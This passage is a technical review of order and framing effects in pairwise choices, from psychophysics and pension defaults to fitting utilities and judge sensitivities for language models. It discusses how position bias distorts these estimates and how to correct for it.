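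Removing the third answer can hide or reverse this lean towards "second". If the observer always guesses "first" when undecided, they choose the first stimulus in 76% of forced choices. If they guess "first" 62% of the time when undecided, the order effect disappears for equal stimuli. In simulations, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found that data with three answers gave more accurate estimates than forced choices or same–different judgments. They also allow for slips, in which an observer reaches one judgment but reports another. Slips that always favour one position resemble inattention, and are again best looked for in easy pairs.

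A third answer, "no preference", separates guessing from the rest of the order effect, but it cannot show whether the rest comes from the value of a position or from a stricter standard for one answer. An undecided zone that is off centre may mean that the observer demands more evidence before saying "first", which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana call decisional bias. But the answers would be exactly the same if the zone were centred and the first stimulus felt weaker.

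### Shifting the curve on instruction

People can convincingly imitate a perceptual bias when asked to. In *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity*, Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011) showed three observers a row of three blurred patches for a fifth of a second. The observers said whether the middle patch was above or below the line between the other two. In some sessions they answered as accurately as they could. In others, they reported the direction when it seemed clear but gave one prearranged answer when unsure.

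The instruction moved the midpoint of each observer's response curve, the displacement at which both answers are equally common. The shifts were 1.57%, 0.63% and 0.65% of the spacing between the patches. The steepness of the curves did not change significantly. Two of the observers then did a similar task with left and right displacements, and the result was the same. In a second experiment, misleading feedback about which answers were correct also shifted the curves, and the steepness changed significantly in only one of five comparisons.

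The undecided-zone model predicts that an observer's curve will become slightly steeper if the observer switches from guessing evenly when undecided to always giving the same answer. Guessing evenly averages two shifted curves, and the average is flatter than either. For the observer who had almost no bias at the start, the predicted spread of the curve fell from about 2.23 to 2.13 (a smaller spread means a steeper curve), and the measured spread fell from 2.29 to 2.13. The data agree with the model, but the predicted change is too small for this experiment to confirm.

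The sample is also small, and two of the three observers were authors who knew the study's purpose. This matters less than it would for a claim about typical behaviour, because the experiment only had to show that a deliberate rule can shift the curve without leaving a visible trace. Observers also compared single displays with an imagined straight line, so the experiment did not measure an order effect.

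Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, extend the warning to pairs. An observer who guesses in favour of one location when unsure will look the same as one whose perception at that location has changed. To separate the two, they mix several conditions at random so that no fixed rule can reproduce the expected pattern. In one experiment, observers watched two patterns moving in opposite directions and then judged which of two test patterns, in the same two places, moved faster. The tests moved left or right in all four combinations. The results for all four fitted a single loss of perceived speed for tests moving the same way as the earlier pattern. A rule such as "say the top one when unsure" could not have produced consistent results across the four combinations.

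In *Shifts of the psychometric function*, a reply to the first study, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that single displays can never separate response bias from perceptual effects without assumptions that can't be checked against the data, but that pairs with an "undecided" answer can. Both remedies work for effects that belong to a stimulus, because an experimenter can present the stimulus in either place. They help less with an order effect, where the suspected influence is the place itself.

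### Language models that answer "A" both times

The same ambiguity arises when researchers fit utilities to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500. The prompt labelled the outcomes A and B and required one of those letters as the answer. The team asked most questions ten times, swapped the outcomes, combined the answers from both orders and fitted a version of Thurstone's model.

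Mazeika and colleagues found that some models persistently gave the same letter in both orders. Larger models did this less often, but it remained in leading ones. In a sample of pairs for which the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues interpret these answers as a learned way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no other, and they offer two main pieces of evidence.

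When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, so it picked a different option each time. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model has a meaningful preference and was indifferent at $3,000.

But a utility bonus for the first option predicts the same six answers. Suppose the bonus is 5 units and, without it, the money is worth 10 units less than the car at $1,000, 1 unit more at $3,000 and 10 units more at $10,000. With a logistic curve, the chooser would give the observed answer at least 98% of the time in every case. Yet it would not be indifferent at $3,000, where it would choose the money 73% of the time without the bonus.

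The other evidence is that fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when the team averaged over both orders than when it did not. Averaging turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, so it should improve predictions if "always A" means indifference. It should also improve them if choosers give a bonus to whichever option comes first, because a model with no term for position makes systematic errors on data from a single order. The improvement therefore shows that ignoring position is a mistake, but it doesn't identify the reason for the position effect. A fairer comparison would include a third model that keeps the two orders separate and estimates b.

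Some evidence suggests that indifference does not explain all order effects. Cai and colleagues tested language-model judges that could declare a tie, and most still showed order effects when they picked a winner. A judge that uses position only to settle ties should stop doing so when it can declare a tie instead. However, some of these judges may have been reluctant to declare ties, and they were comparing the quality of two responses, which is a different task from choosing between states of the world.

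Later work on fitted utilities still averages over the two orders without testing this interpretation. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, elicited choices from seven newer models, showing each pair in both orders with output randomness set to zero. A model that chooses by position then votes once for each option, which again counts as a 50–50 split. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average.

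Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. In decisive comparisons, blind judges preferred text written for a high-utility outcome over text written for a low-utility one 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the models to try harder produced the better text 76.8% of the time. So even when a model ranks outcomes consistently, those outcomes may not act as incentives, and it is safest to treat a utility fitted to these choices as a summary of the choices.

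Three further tests could separate the explanations for "always A":

- Add "no preference" as a third answer, and check whether the pairs that produced "A" twice now produce it.
- Give the second outcome the letter A in half of the prompts. In the original prompt the first outcome is always A, so a liking for the letter looks the same as a liking for first place.
- Vary the sum of money in small steps, and find the whole range over which the answer is "A" in both orders.

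The last test also helps distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. If a model answers "A" in both orders for the car against $3,000 and again for the car against $4,000, but always takes $4,000 over $3,000, it cannot be indifferent in both cases, because the two sums would then have to be equally good. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) uses an abstract example with this structure to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness, in which the chooser cannot compare two options. The undecided zone describes this kind of indecisiveness, since a small improvement in one option need not settle the choice.

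### Consequences for utilities

If first place only settles ties, option A has the same utility wherever it appears. Moving a product to the top of a page would then increase its sales without making it any better for the people who buy it. If choosers value the position itself, the total value of the choice includes it. For example, the first of two wines may taste better because the drinker's palate is fresh. That extra enjoyment should count when predicting how much people will enjoy the glass, but not when comparing the wines themselves.

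Both readings give the same estimated gap between A and B if the chooser always takes the first option when undecided. The estimates differ if the chooser does this less consistently, as in the 80/50 table, where the gap could be 0.69 or 1.16. Adding a third answer is therefore more useful to a researcher who needs the size of the gap than to one who needs only the ranking.

The distinction also affects the prices that researchers infer from utilities. If they treat the answers at $3,000 as indifference, they will value the car at exactly $3,000. GPT-4o's six answers show only that the equivalent sum is between $1,000 and $10,000. Testing more sums within that range would identify the lowest and highest at which "A" wins in both orders. If choices are nearly free of noise, the car's value lies midway between these two sums on the utility scale, whether the model always picks "A" because of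 a constant bonus or a symmetric undecided zone.

Swapping the order of the options cannot detect a tie-breaking habit that favours an option rather than a position, such as always taking the familiar brand. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider someone who picks x over y 99% of the time. They allow that this person might be indifferent and settle ties heavily in favour of x, but find a strict preference with occasional mistakes more plausible. The habit would give the same choice rate in both orders, and a random utility model would count it as part of x's utility.

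## What can be learned about a group whose choices depend on the framing?

The 80/50 chooser's percentages come from one person answering the same question many times. Surveys, referendums and pension schemes usually ask many people once each, so each percentage is a share of people. The frame is also often a wording or a default (the option people get if they do nothing) rather than a position. Suppose 70% of people choose x under one wording and 40% of a similar group choose it under another. We can't tell from these figures alone whether most people prefer x or y.

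### Why averaging two wordings is not neutral

One response is to average the log-odds from the two framings. This removes a constant advantage for first place when the framings are the two orders, but the effects of two wordings need not cancel. If one wording adds 1 to x's log-odds and the other adds 0.2, the average overstates x's advantage by 0.6. The researcher cannot determine this error from the choices, because there are three unknowns (the utility gap and the two wording effects) and only two choice rates. The average also depends on which wordings the researcher tried.

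Defaults look more like positions, since exactly one option is the default, but one default may have a stronger effect than the other. For example, if joining a pension plan takes one click and leaving it takes a phone call, enrolment gains more from being the default than non-enrolment does.

Averaging the shares themselves causes another problem. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that randomising a referendum's wording pulls the result towards 50%, which matters if the proposal needs more than a simple majority. Suppose it needs 60%, and 70% vote yes under one wording and 46% under the other. With half the ballots in each wording, 58% vote yes and the proposal fails. But if the difference comes from 24% of voters who follow whichever wording they see, then 46% always vote yes and 30% always vote no. Among voters whose answer does not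 depend on the wording, 60.5% are in favour.

### Separating consistent people from followers

Goldin and Reck show when a researcher can do this calculation without seeing anyone under both frames. They make four assumptions:

- **Frame separability:** the frame does not change which option a person prefers. A switch from hot chocolate in winter to ice cream in summer would not count as a framing effect, because the season changes what people want.
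- **Frame exogeneity:** the frame people get is unrelated to what they would choose under either frame. Random assignment guarantees this, and it allows the two percentages to describe the same population.
- **The consistency principle:** anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- **Frame monotonicity:** the frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

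Under monotonicity, the 40% of the group in the example who choose x when the frame favours y would also choose x when it favours x. Similarly, the 30% who choose y when the frame favours x would choose y under either frame. The remaining 30% follow the frame.

| | Chooses x when the frame favours y | Chooses y when the frame favours y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses x when the frame favours x | 40% | 30% |
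| Chooses y when the frame favours x | 0% | 30% |

So 70% of people are consistent, and 40/70, or 57%, of them prefer x. This calculation requires no link function and no assumption about how strongly anyone prefers x. It works whether people follow the frame out of inertia, inattention or a wish to save effort, as long as the four assumptions hold.

The estimate becomes less precise as the number of consistent people falls. With 200 people in each frame, the formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for the 57%. If only 20% of the group were consistent, with the same split between x and y, the standard error would be 7.4 points.

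Monotonicity is the assumption most likely to fail in a mixed group. Some people may be defiers, who choose x only when the frame favours y. Because exogeneity puts equal shares of defiers in each frame, the calculation counts half of them as always choosing x and half as always choosing y, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 10% of the group in the example are defiers, only 30% always choose x and 20% always choose y, so 60% of consistent people prefer x. Without monotonicity, 57% is therefore a lower bound on that share.

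### What the followers prefer

The four assumptions do not determine which option the followers prefer. The share of the population that prefers x could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if all the followers prefer y, to 70%, if they all prefer x. Most people prefer x only if more than a third of the followers do.

Without monotonicity, the population share in the example could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, a much wider range. Even if a majority chooses x under both frames, most people may not prefer x. Suppose 60% choose x under one frame and 70% under the other, and the group consists of 30% who always choose x, 40% followers and 30% defiers. If all the followers and defiers prefer y, 70% of the population prefers y.

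Finding the population share more exactly is a selection problem, like estimating average wages when only people with jobs report a wage. Consistent people may differ from followers in what they prefer. Goldin and Reck give the exact correction:

population share = share among consistent people − cov(Y*, C) / P(C)

Here Y* is 1 for someone who prefers x, C is 1 for someone who is consistent, both are 0 otherwise, and P(C) is the share who are consistent. If preference and consistency are unrelated, the covariance is zero and 57% of the whole population prefers x. They might be unrelated if following the frame were a general habit. That is less likely if people follow the frame when little is at stake for them, because those who prefer x may care more about the choice than those who prefer y.

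Suppose utility gaps are normally distributed across the group, and everyone whose gap is below a fixed threshold in absolute value follows the frame. The 70% and 40% shares then imply that 51% of those who follow the frame, and 55% of the whole group, prefer x.

Researchers can also compare people with similar characteristics. Suppose half the group has experience with the choice and half doesn't:

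| | Choose x, frame favours x | Choose x, frame favours y | Consistent | Consistent people who prefer x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 80% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Inexperienced | 60% | 20% | 60% | 33% |

If followers have the same preferences as consistent people with the same experience, the population share is the average of 75% and 33%, or 54%. This is lower than 57% because inexperienced people, who like x less, are more often followers.

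Another method is to change how easily the frame sways people. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument, and their examples include time pressure and memorising a ten-digit number. Suppose a randomly chosen part of the group receives a warning about the frame, and the shares choosing x under the two frames become 55% and 45%. Consistent people now make up 90% of that part instead of 70%. The share who always choose x has risen by 5 points, so a quarter of the newly consistent people prefer x. The share of the whole population that prefers x must lie between 45% and 55%. These conclusions assume that the warning makes nobody less consistent and does not change which option anyone prefers.

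### Enrolment in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees joined the firm's pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, with a contribution of 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Under both rules, the firm added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary.

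Under the opt-in rule 49.1% of employees enrolled, and under the opt-out rule 85.9% did. The method implies that 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and that 77.7% of these preferred to enrol (standard error 0.6 points). The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what else the researcher assumes:

| Assumptions | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Separability, exogeneity and the consistency principle | 35% to 100% |
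| The same, plus monotonicity | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as likely as others to prefer enrolment | 49% to 78% |
| All four, and followers match consistent employees with the same pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
| All four, and within each such group only the size of the utility gap determines who follows the default | 69% |

Employees were not randomly assigned to a rule, so exogeneity requires that those hired before the change were similar to those hired after it. The two cohorts had similar recorded characteristics. Enrolment was higher under the opt-out rule in every demographic group, as monotonicity predicts, but this would also be true if each group contained a few defiers.

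Groups in which more employees were consistent also had a larger share who preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent employees in the higher-paid group were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment than those in the lower-paid group. So 77.7% is probably too high an estimate of the share of the whole workforce who prefer to enrol.

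Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, the estimates suggest that most preferred not to enrol. They may have put too much weight on having money now. That would violate the consistency principle, because a person can make the same mistake under both rules. Goldin and Reck offer another explanation, which is that employees kept the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years. Groups that were more likely to stay also had a stronger preference for enrolment. This supports their explanation but does not rule out the first, since impatience could also be more common in groups that tend to leave.

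### Choosing and rejecting

People should end up with the same option whether they are asked which of two to choose or which to reject. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that they often don't. In his best-known problem, participants decided which of two divorcing parents should have custody of a child. One parent was average in most respects. The other had clear strengths, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear weaknesses, such as a lot of work travel. Of the participants asked which parent to award custody to, 64% chose the parent with strengths and weaknesses. Of those asked which parent to deny custody to, 55% chose the same parent.

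Shafir's explanation was that people look for strengths when choosing and for weaknesses when rejecting. The mixed parent, who had both marked strengths and marked weaknesses, was favoured by 64% of people asked which parent should be awarded custody, but by only 45% of those asked which should be denied it. If the wording moved people in only one direction, 81% would favour the same parent under both wordings, and 56% of those preferred the mixed parent. The preferences of the other 19% are unknown, so the share of the whole group that preferred the mixed parent could be anywhere from 45% to 64%, and we can't tell which parent the majority preferred.

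The result has been hard to reproduce with the original materials. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people. Two problems, both about lotteries, produced results similar to his, two produced the opposite result and four showed no effect. In the custody problem, 54.3% awarded custody to the mixed parent and 47.5% denied it. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had tested the custody problem on thousands of people in several countries. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an online record of replications, lists the Many Labs 2 result as a small effect in the opposite direction.

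Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, argue that the descriptions of the parents no longer mean what they did in 1993. People they surveyed rated traits that had once seemed neutral, such as average working hours, as clearly positive. They then gave 552 people a new version with updated traits. When asked which parent to award custody to, 71% chose the mixed parent, and when asked which parent to deny custody to, 57% did. In a second new version, the two percentages added up to 119%, the same total as in 1993.

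Participants who misread "deny" as "award" could also raise the total above 100%, but about two thirds of the deny group would have had to misread it to produce the 71% and 57%. The new versions are therefore good evidence that the wording can still change people's choices. They are weaker evidence of how often it does so in everyday decisions, because Shafir and Cheek selected the traits to suit the theory and tested only the custody problem.

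Douglas Wedell proposed a rival theory in 1997 that casts doubt on monotonicity. In his account, people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, and so give more weight to the differences between the options when choosing. If this applies to individuals, the word "award" pushes people who think the mixed parent is better towards that parent and everyone else away. These shifts could cancel in the group's totals. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' custody problem, the shares favouring the mixed parent were nearly equal under the two framings, at 54.3% and 52.5%. Without monotonicity, those shares are compatible with anything from 7% to 100% of people preferring the mixed parent.

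### Labellers who see both orders

Researchers who collect preference labels can show every labeller the same pair in both orders. Goldin and Reck note that consistent people are trivial to identify when everyone faces both frames, though seeing one frame first may affect the answer under the other.

Suppose 70% of labellers pick response A when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. These shares could come from very different panels:

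| Panel | A both times | B both times | First both times | Second both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, nobody favours second place | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Fixed answers, a few favour second place | 35% | 25% | 35% | 5% |
| Identical labellers who answer at random with these probabilities | 28% | 18% | 42% | 12% |

Observing choices in both orders removes the need to assume monotonicity, because defiers appear in the last column. This is especially useful for panels of language models, since some judges in Liu and colleagues' data strongly favoured the first response and others the second.

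When answers are random, a labeller can pick the same response in both orders without preferring it. In the panel of identical labellers, 46% pick the same response in both orders, and 61% of those pick A. But all the labellers have the same utilities, and if first place helps both responses equally, they all value A more. The 18% who pick B in both orders do so by chance. Asking each labeller more than once in each order would distinguish random answers from fixed ones. Labellers with fixed answers would never change their answer while the order stayed the same, whereas the identical labellers would change theirs on 42% of repeats with A first and 48% with B first.

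The constant-b model gives the same result for all three panels. With a logistic curve, the utility gap is 0.22 in A's favour and b is 0.63, so labellers would pick A 55.5% of the time if order had no effect. This result describes every labeller in the panel of identical labellers, but it may not describe any in the panels with fixed answers, where each labeller always gives the same answer in a given order.

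The model's 55.5% estimates how often the panel would pick A without an order effect, while the 57% from Goldin and Reck's method estimates the share of consistent people, those unaffected by order, who prefer A. The two figures are close here, but they need not be. If 95% picked A when it came first and 40% when it came second, the model would give 78% and Goldin and Reck's method 89%.

The model's figure is also the share of all labellers who prefer A if each labeller has a fixed utility gap and follows the order whenever that gap is smaller than b, and if the gaps vary across the panel according to the logistic curve. The model is then another version of the assumption that people follow the frame when little is at stake.

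### Whose choices should count?

Some economists doubt that the 30% who follow the frame have a preference to discover. On that view, they should not count towards either option, and the 57% is the final answer.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a standard based entirely on choice. It ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. This relation has no cycles, and they describe it as the most discerning standard that never overrules a choice. In the 70/40 example, it would rank x above y for 40% of people and y above x for 30%, and leave the options unranked for the followers. Where choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel accept the ambiguity, but let researchers exclude choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people.

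Goldin and Reck object that this approach provides no information about the people whose choices the frame determines, and that researchers rarely see anyone under more than one frame. Randomness is also a problem, because the 80/50 chooser sometimes picks A and sometimes B in both orders. A rule that ranks A above B only if the person never chooses B would therefore leave the two unranked. Even someone who picked A 99% of the time in both orders would eventually choose B and fail to meet this condition.

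Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume instead that people have stable preferences and that some mental process distorts them. The researcher proposes a process, checks whether it can explain the choices and then infers the preferences. In their example, someone considers options a, b and c in alphabetical order. On Mondays they take c whenever it is available, and otherwise a. On Fridays they take a whenever it is available, and otherwise c, so Bernheim and Rangel's standard cannot rank a and c.

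Suppose this person takes the first option that seems good enough, or the best one available if none does. On Mondays they pass over a and take c, so a was not good enough and they must prefer c to a. On Fridays they have lower standards and stop at a before reaching c. The data can also rule out a proposed process. If the person settled for the last option when nothing was good enough, they would take b on Mondays when offered only a and b, but they take a.

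The two approaches can give opposite answers. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. Bernheim and Rangel's standard ranks b above a, because b is above a both times. But if we assume that whenever the person reverses two options that are far apart in their true ranking, they also reverse everything in between, only two true rankings could produce both observed rankings: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both place a above b. This conclusion depends on the assumed process, and Goldin and Reck note that it is often hard to tell from choices which process produced them. Their method needs less detail about the process but cannot determine what followers prefer without further assumptions.

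All three approaches require the researcher to decide which features of a choice are frames. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking which features would remain if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if a planner chooses it, but the order in which a salesperson named the cars no longer matters, so the order is a frame.

A frame can also carry information. Employees might take automatic enrolment as advice from their employer, and the default could then change what they want. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened at the firm they studied, because employees who had not been enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate. Position can also give people a reason to favour the first option, as when they know that a search engine puts its best results first. A labeller who knows that the order is random has no such reason.

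The set of options may matter in the same way. Goldin and Reck list the presence of an irrelevant extra option as a possible frame. But Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky report, from a laboratory experiment on redistribution and surveys about important economic decisions, that preferences themselves depend on which options are available. When they do, separability fails, and two different choices may both be what the person wanted at the time.

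## When does order bias turn into apparent noise?

Order bias looks like noise when every option comes first equally often and the researcher then ignores the order. Balancing the orders stops first place from favouring any particular option, but position still influences individual choices. If the model has no term for position, that influence becomes part of the random error. Because the amount of randomness sets the unit of the utility scale, every utility gap then looks smaller than it is, which statisticians call attenuation.

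### Why averaging flattens the curve

Suppose that A's utility exceeds B's by g, that first place adds a constant b to an option's log-odds, and that the link function F is logistic. Averaged over the two orders, the probability of picking A is

m(g) = (F(g + b) + F(g − b)) / 2

When the options are equal, F(b) and F(−b) add up to 1, so the order bias cancels and each option wins half the time, averaged over the two orders. When they are unequal, averaging moves the rates closer to 50%. F is steepest at zero, so if A is the better option, being first raises its chances less than being second lowers them. The 80/50 chooser would pick A 66.7% of the time if position had no effect. First place raises that rate by 13.3 points and second place lowers it by 16.7, so the average is 65%.

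The size of the loss is simplest to derive near equal utility:

1. The slope of the logistic curve at x is F(x)(1 − F(x)). Between equal options with no order effect, this is 1/4.
2. With an order effect, the two orders put the chooser at b and −b. The slope is F(b)(1 − F(b)) at both points, so the averaged curve has that slope too.
3. Dividing by 1/4 gives 4F(b)(1 − F(b)), which equals 1 − (2F(b) − 1)².
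4. The quantity 2F(b) − 1 is the chance of picking the first of two equal options minus the chance of picking the second. Call this net preference D.

When the two options have nearly equal utility, the slope of the averaged curve is therefore 1 − D² times its true value. Liu and colleagues derive this factor in their work on language-model judges. Because D is squared, a preference for second place flattens the curve as much as an equal preference for first, and small preferences have little effect. A D of 0.1 reduces the slope by 1%, a D of 0.3 by 9% and a D of 0.8 by 64%. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it seems to respond to quality about a third as strongly as it does.

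In an ordinary linear regression, leaving out an influence that is balanced across the other variables does not change their estimated effects. Logistic models lack this property, which statisticians call collapsibility, so omitting any balanced influence on choice, not only position, flattens the fitted curve.

The loss from averaging changes with the true gap between the options. The table shows the log-odds of the averaged rate, which would equal the true gap if averaging caused no loss.

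| True gap | Averaged, b = 1 | Averaged, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

With b = 2, averaging removes more than half of a gap of 1 but only 39% of a gap of 3. The amount removed grows with the gap but never exceeds log(cosh b), which is 0.43 for b = 1 and 1.32 for b = 2. The averaged curve is therefore too flat in the middle but close to the correct steepness at the ends, so no logistic curve can match it exactly.

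The Bradley–Terry model requires gaps to add up. In the last column, two gaps of 1 appear as 0.45 each, or 0.90 together, while a gap of 2 appears as 1.05. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the averaged rates is therefore misspecified, and the amount of shrinkage depends on which pairs the study includes. Cai and colleagues point out that the fit can still be close. Over a narrow range of gaps, averaging acts almost like a change of scale, which leaves the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps intact. That may be harmless for a single chooser, but it matters when a researcher compares or combines choosers whose order effects differ.

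Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids the shrinkage if the order effect is additive. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model choosing among K options. The method rotates the list K times, so that each option occupies each position once, and averages the logarithms of the model's probabilities. If an option's score is the sum of a value for the option and a value for its position, the positions add the same total to every option, and the average recovers the options' values exactly. Reversing the list after this correction still changed the answer on 13.8% of items in one test set and 18.3% in another. A purely additive position effect would not produce these changes, but an effect of which options are next to each other could, because rotation does not control for it.

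### Three ways to use the same answers

Averaging the two orders shrinks the 80/50 chooser's utility gap from 0.69 to 0.62. D is one third for this chooser, so the formula predicts that 89% of the gap will remain, which is almost exactly right.

Many researchers instead ask about each pair once in each order and keep only the pairs where the same option wins both times. If the two trials are independent, A wins both with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and B wins both with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. A therefore wins 80% of the remaining pairs, which implies a gap of 1.39.

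Keeping only the pairs in which the same option wins in both orders gives an estimated gap exactly twice the true gap g, for any order effect b. The odds of A winning both trials rather than B are the product of A's odds in the two orders. On the log-odds scale, this is (g + b) + (g − b) = 2g, so the order effect cancels but the preference is counted twice. A chooser who is moderately noisy and strongly influenced by position therefore looks unusually decisive.

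Halving the filtered estimate would correct it. With 100 swapped pairs, the halved estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, compared with 0.16 for a model that includes b, so discarding half the pairs loses little precision. But the correction relies on the two trials being independent, and some judges repeat their earlier choice.

Consider a language model with its output randomness set to zero, comparing answers from two systems on many prompts. It always gives the same verdict on the same prompt in the same order, and its verdicts vary only because one system does better on some prompts and worse on others. Let the difference it registers on each prompt be g plus a deviation that belongs to the prompt and stays the same when the answers trade places. Then:

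- System A wins in both orders when the difference exceeds b, which happens on F(g − b) = 50% of prompts.
- System B wins in both orders when the difference is below −b, which happens on 1 − F(g + b) = 20% of prompts.
- Whichever answer comes first wins on the other 30%.

This judge still picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. But A now wins 50 of every 70 pairs that pass the filter, so the estimated gap is 0.92, and halving it would give 0.46. For a judge like this, the filter multiplies the gap by a factor that rises from near 1 when the order effect is tiny to near 2 when it is very large, so no fixed correction works.

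| Method | Independent trials | Judge that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two orders | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Keep pairs with the same winner | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Include b in the model | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The estimates from averaging and from modelling b are the same in both columns because they use only the two percentages. The filter's result also depends on how the two answers to each pair are related. How often the second option wins both times helps show which case applies. This happens in 10% of pairs when trials are independent and never when the judge repeats itself. Real judges probably fall between the two, since some of their variation comes from the prompt and some from the trial.

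### Judges that seem insensitive to quality

Attenuation has practical consequences when researchers use fitted models to decide which judges to trust. Liu and colleagues studied this with a model they call OSCAR. It gives each response-writing system one quality score s, shared by all judges, and gives each judge a sensitivity γ, which controls how strongly quality affects that judge's verdicts. The log-odds that a judge picks the first response are

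γ × (s of first − s of second) + b + length effect + family effect

The last two terms account for any preference a judge has for longer responses or for responses from its own model family. Each judge has its own γ, b, length effect and family effect.

Earlier models of this kind had sensitivities but no b, and researchers often read a low sensitivity as a sign of an unreliable judge. Liu and colleagues ranked eight judges with published sensitivities by sensitivity and by how unevenly they chose between the two positions, and found that one ranking was almost exactly the reverse of the other (rank correlation −0.98). Kimi-k2-thinking-turbo had the smallest imbalance and the highest sensitivity, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the largest imbalance and the lowest sensitivity. Attenuation would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if poor judges relied more on position.

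To test the 1 − D² factor, the team used the In-House data. They estimated quality scores and each judge's b on 594 questions. On 198 other questions they then estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, once without b and once with b held at its earlier value. If the formula is right, the sensitivity without b should be 1 − D² times the sensitivity with it. These are six of the judges:

| Judge | D | Sensitivity without b | With b | Ratio | 1 − D² |
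|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.71 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| cogito-v2-preview-llama-109B | −0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| deepseek-chat | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Across 15 judges, the correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99. On average, the observed ratio was 1.03 times the predicted one (95% interval 0.98 to 1.08). Sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 judges when the model included b, but the interval for the increase excluded zero for only six.

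This test is less demanding than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. Each fit sets the sensitivity so that the predicted wins of higher-scoring responses match their actual wins. Near equal quality, one unit of score difference changes the predicted probability by γ/4 without b and by γF(b)(1 − F(b)) with it. If the orders are balanced and the gaps are small, both fits must account for the same surplus of wins, so the sensitivity estimated without b comes out at 1 − D² times the one estimated with it, whatever the judges answered. The result therefore shows that the formula describes how much omitting b lowers the estimated sensitivity in data like these, but it cannot show that the higher estimate is the true one.

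The 14% to 23% reduction in log loss on new prompts is better evidence that the position effects are real. Judges also differed in sensitivity after the correction. Even with position, length and family effects in the model, giving each judge its own sensitivity improved predictions on every data set.

Averaging verdicts from both orders did not solve the problem. In the In-House data, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity after averaging was 54% of the estimate from the model with b, and gemma-3n-E4B's was 71%. The median for the 15 judges was 93%, so most lost little. This is consistent with the squared term in the formula, since eleven of the 18 In-House judges have an absolute D below 0.36, which reduces the slope by less than 13%.

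Liu and colleagues then considered a researcher who drops the three least sensitive judges. Including b changed which three would be dropped on In-House, UltraFeedback and MT-Bench, but not on Chatbot Arena. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, and its sensitivity, on a scale that allows comparison between fits, rose from 0.014 to 0.604. Without b, the researcher would have dropped Mixtral-8x7B as almost pure noise.

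Adding b can also change the ranking of the systems under evaluation. On MT-Bench, the model without b ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding b reversed them, which matched the ranking from human votes on the same responses. Only one pair of neighbours among six systems swapped, so this is weak evidence that rankings generally improve. The corrected scores also predicted the human votes slightly better, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560.

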